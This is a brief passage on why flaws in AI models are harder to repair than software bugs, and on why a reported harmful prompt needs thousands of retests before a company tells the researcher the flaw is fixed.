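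AI flaws are also harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, while retraining a model may only make a harmful answer less likely. If 100 attempts after a repair produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the company should test the prompt thousands of times before telling the researcher that the flaw is gone.
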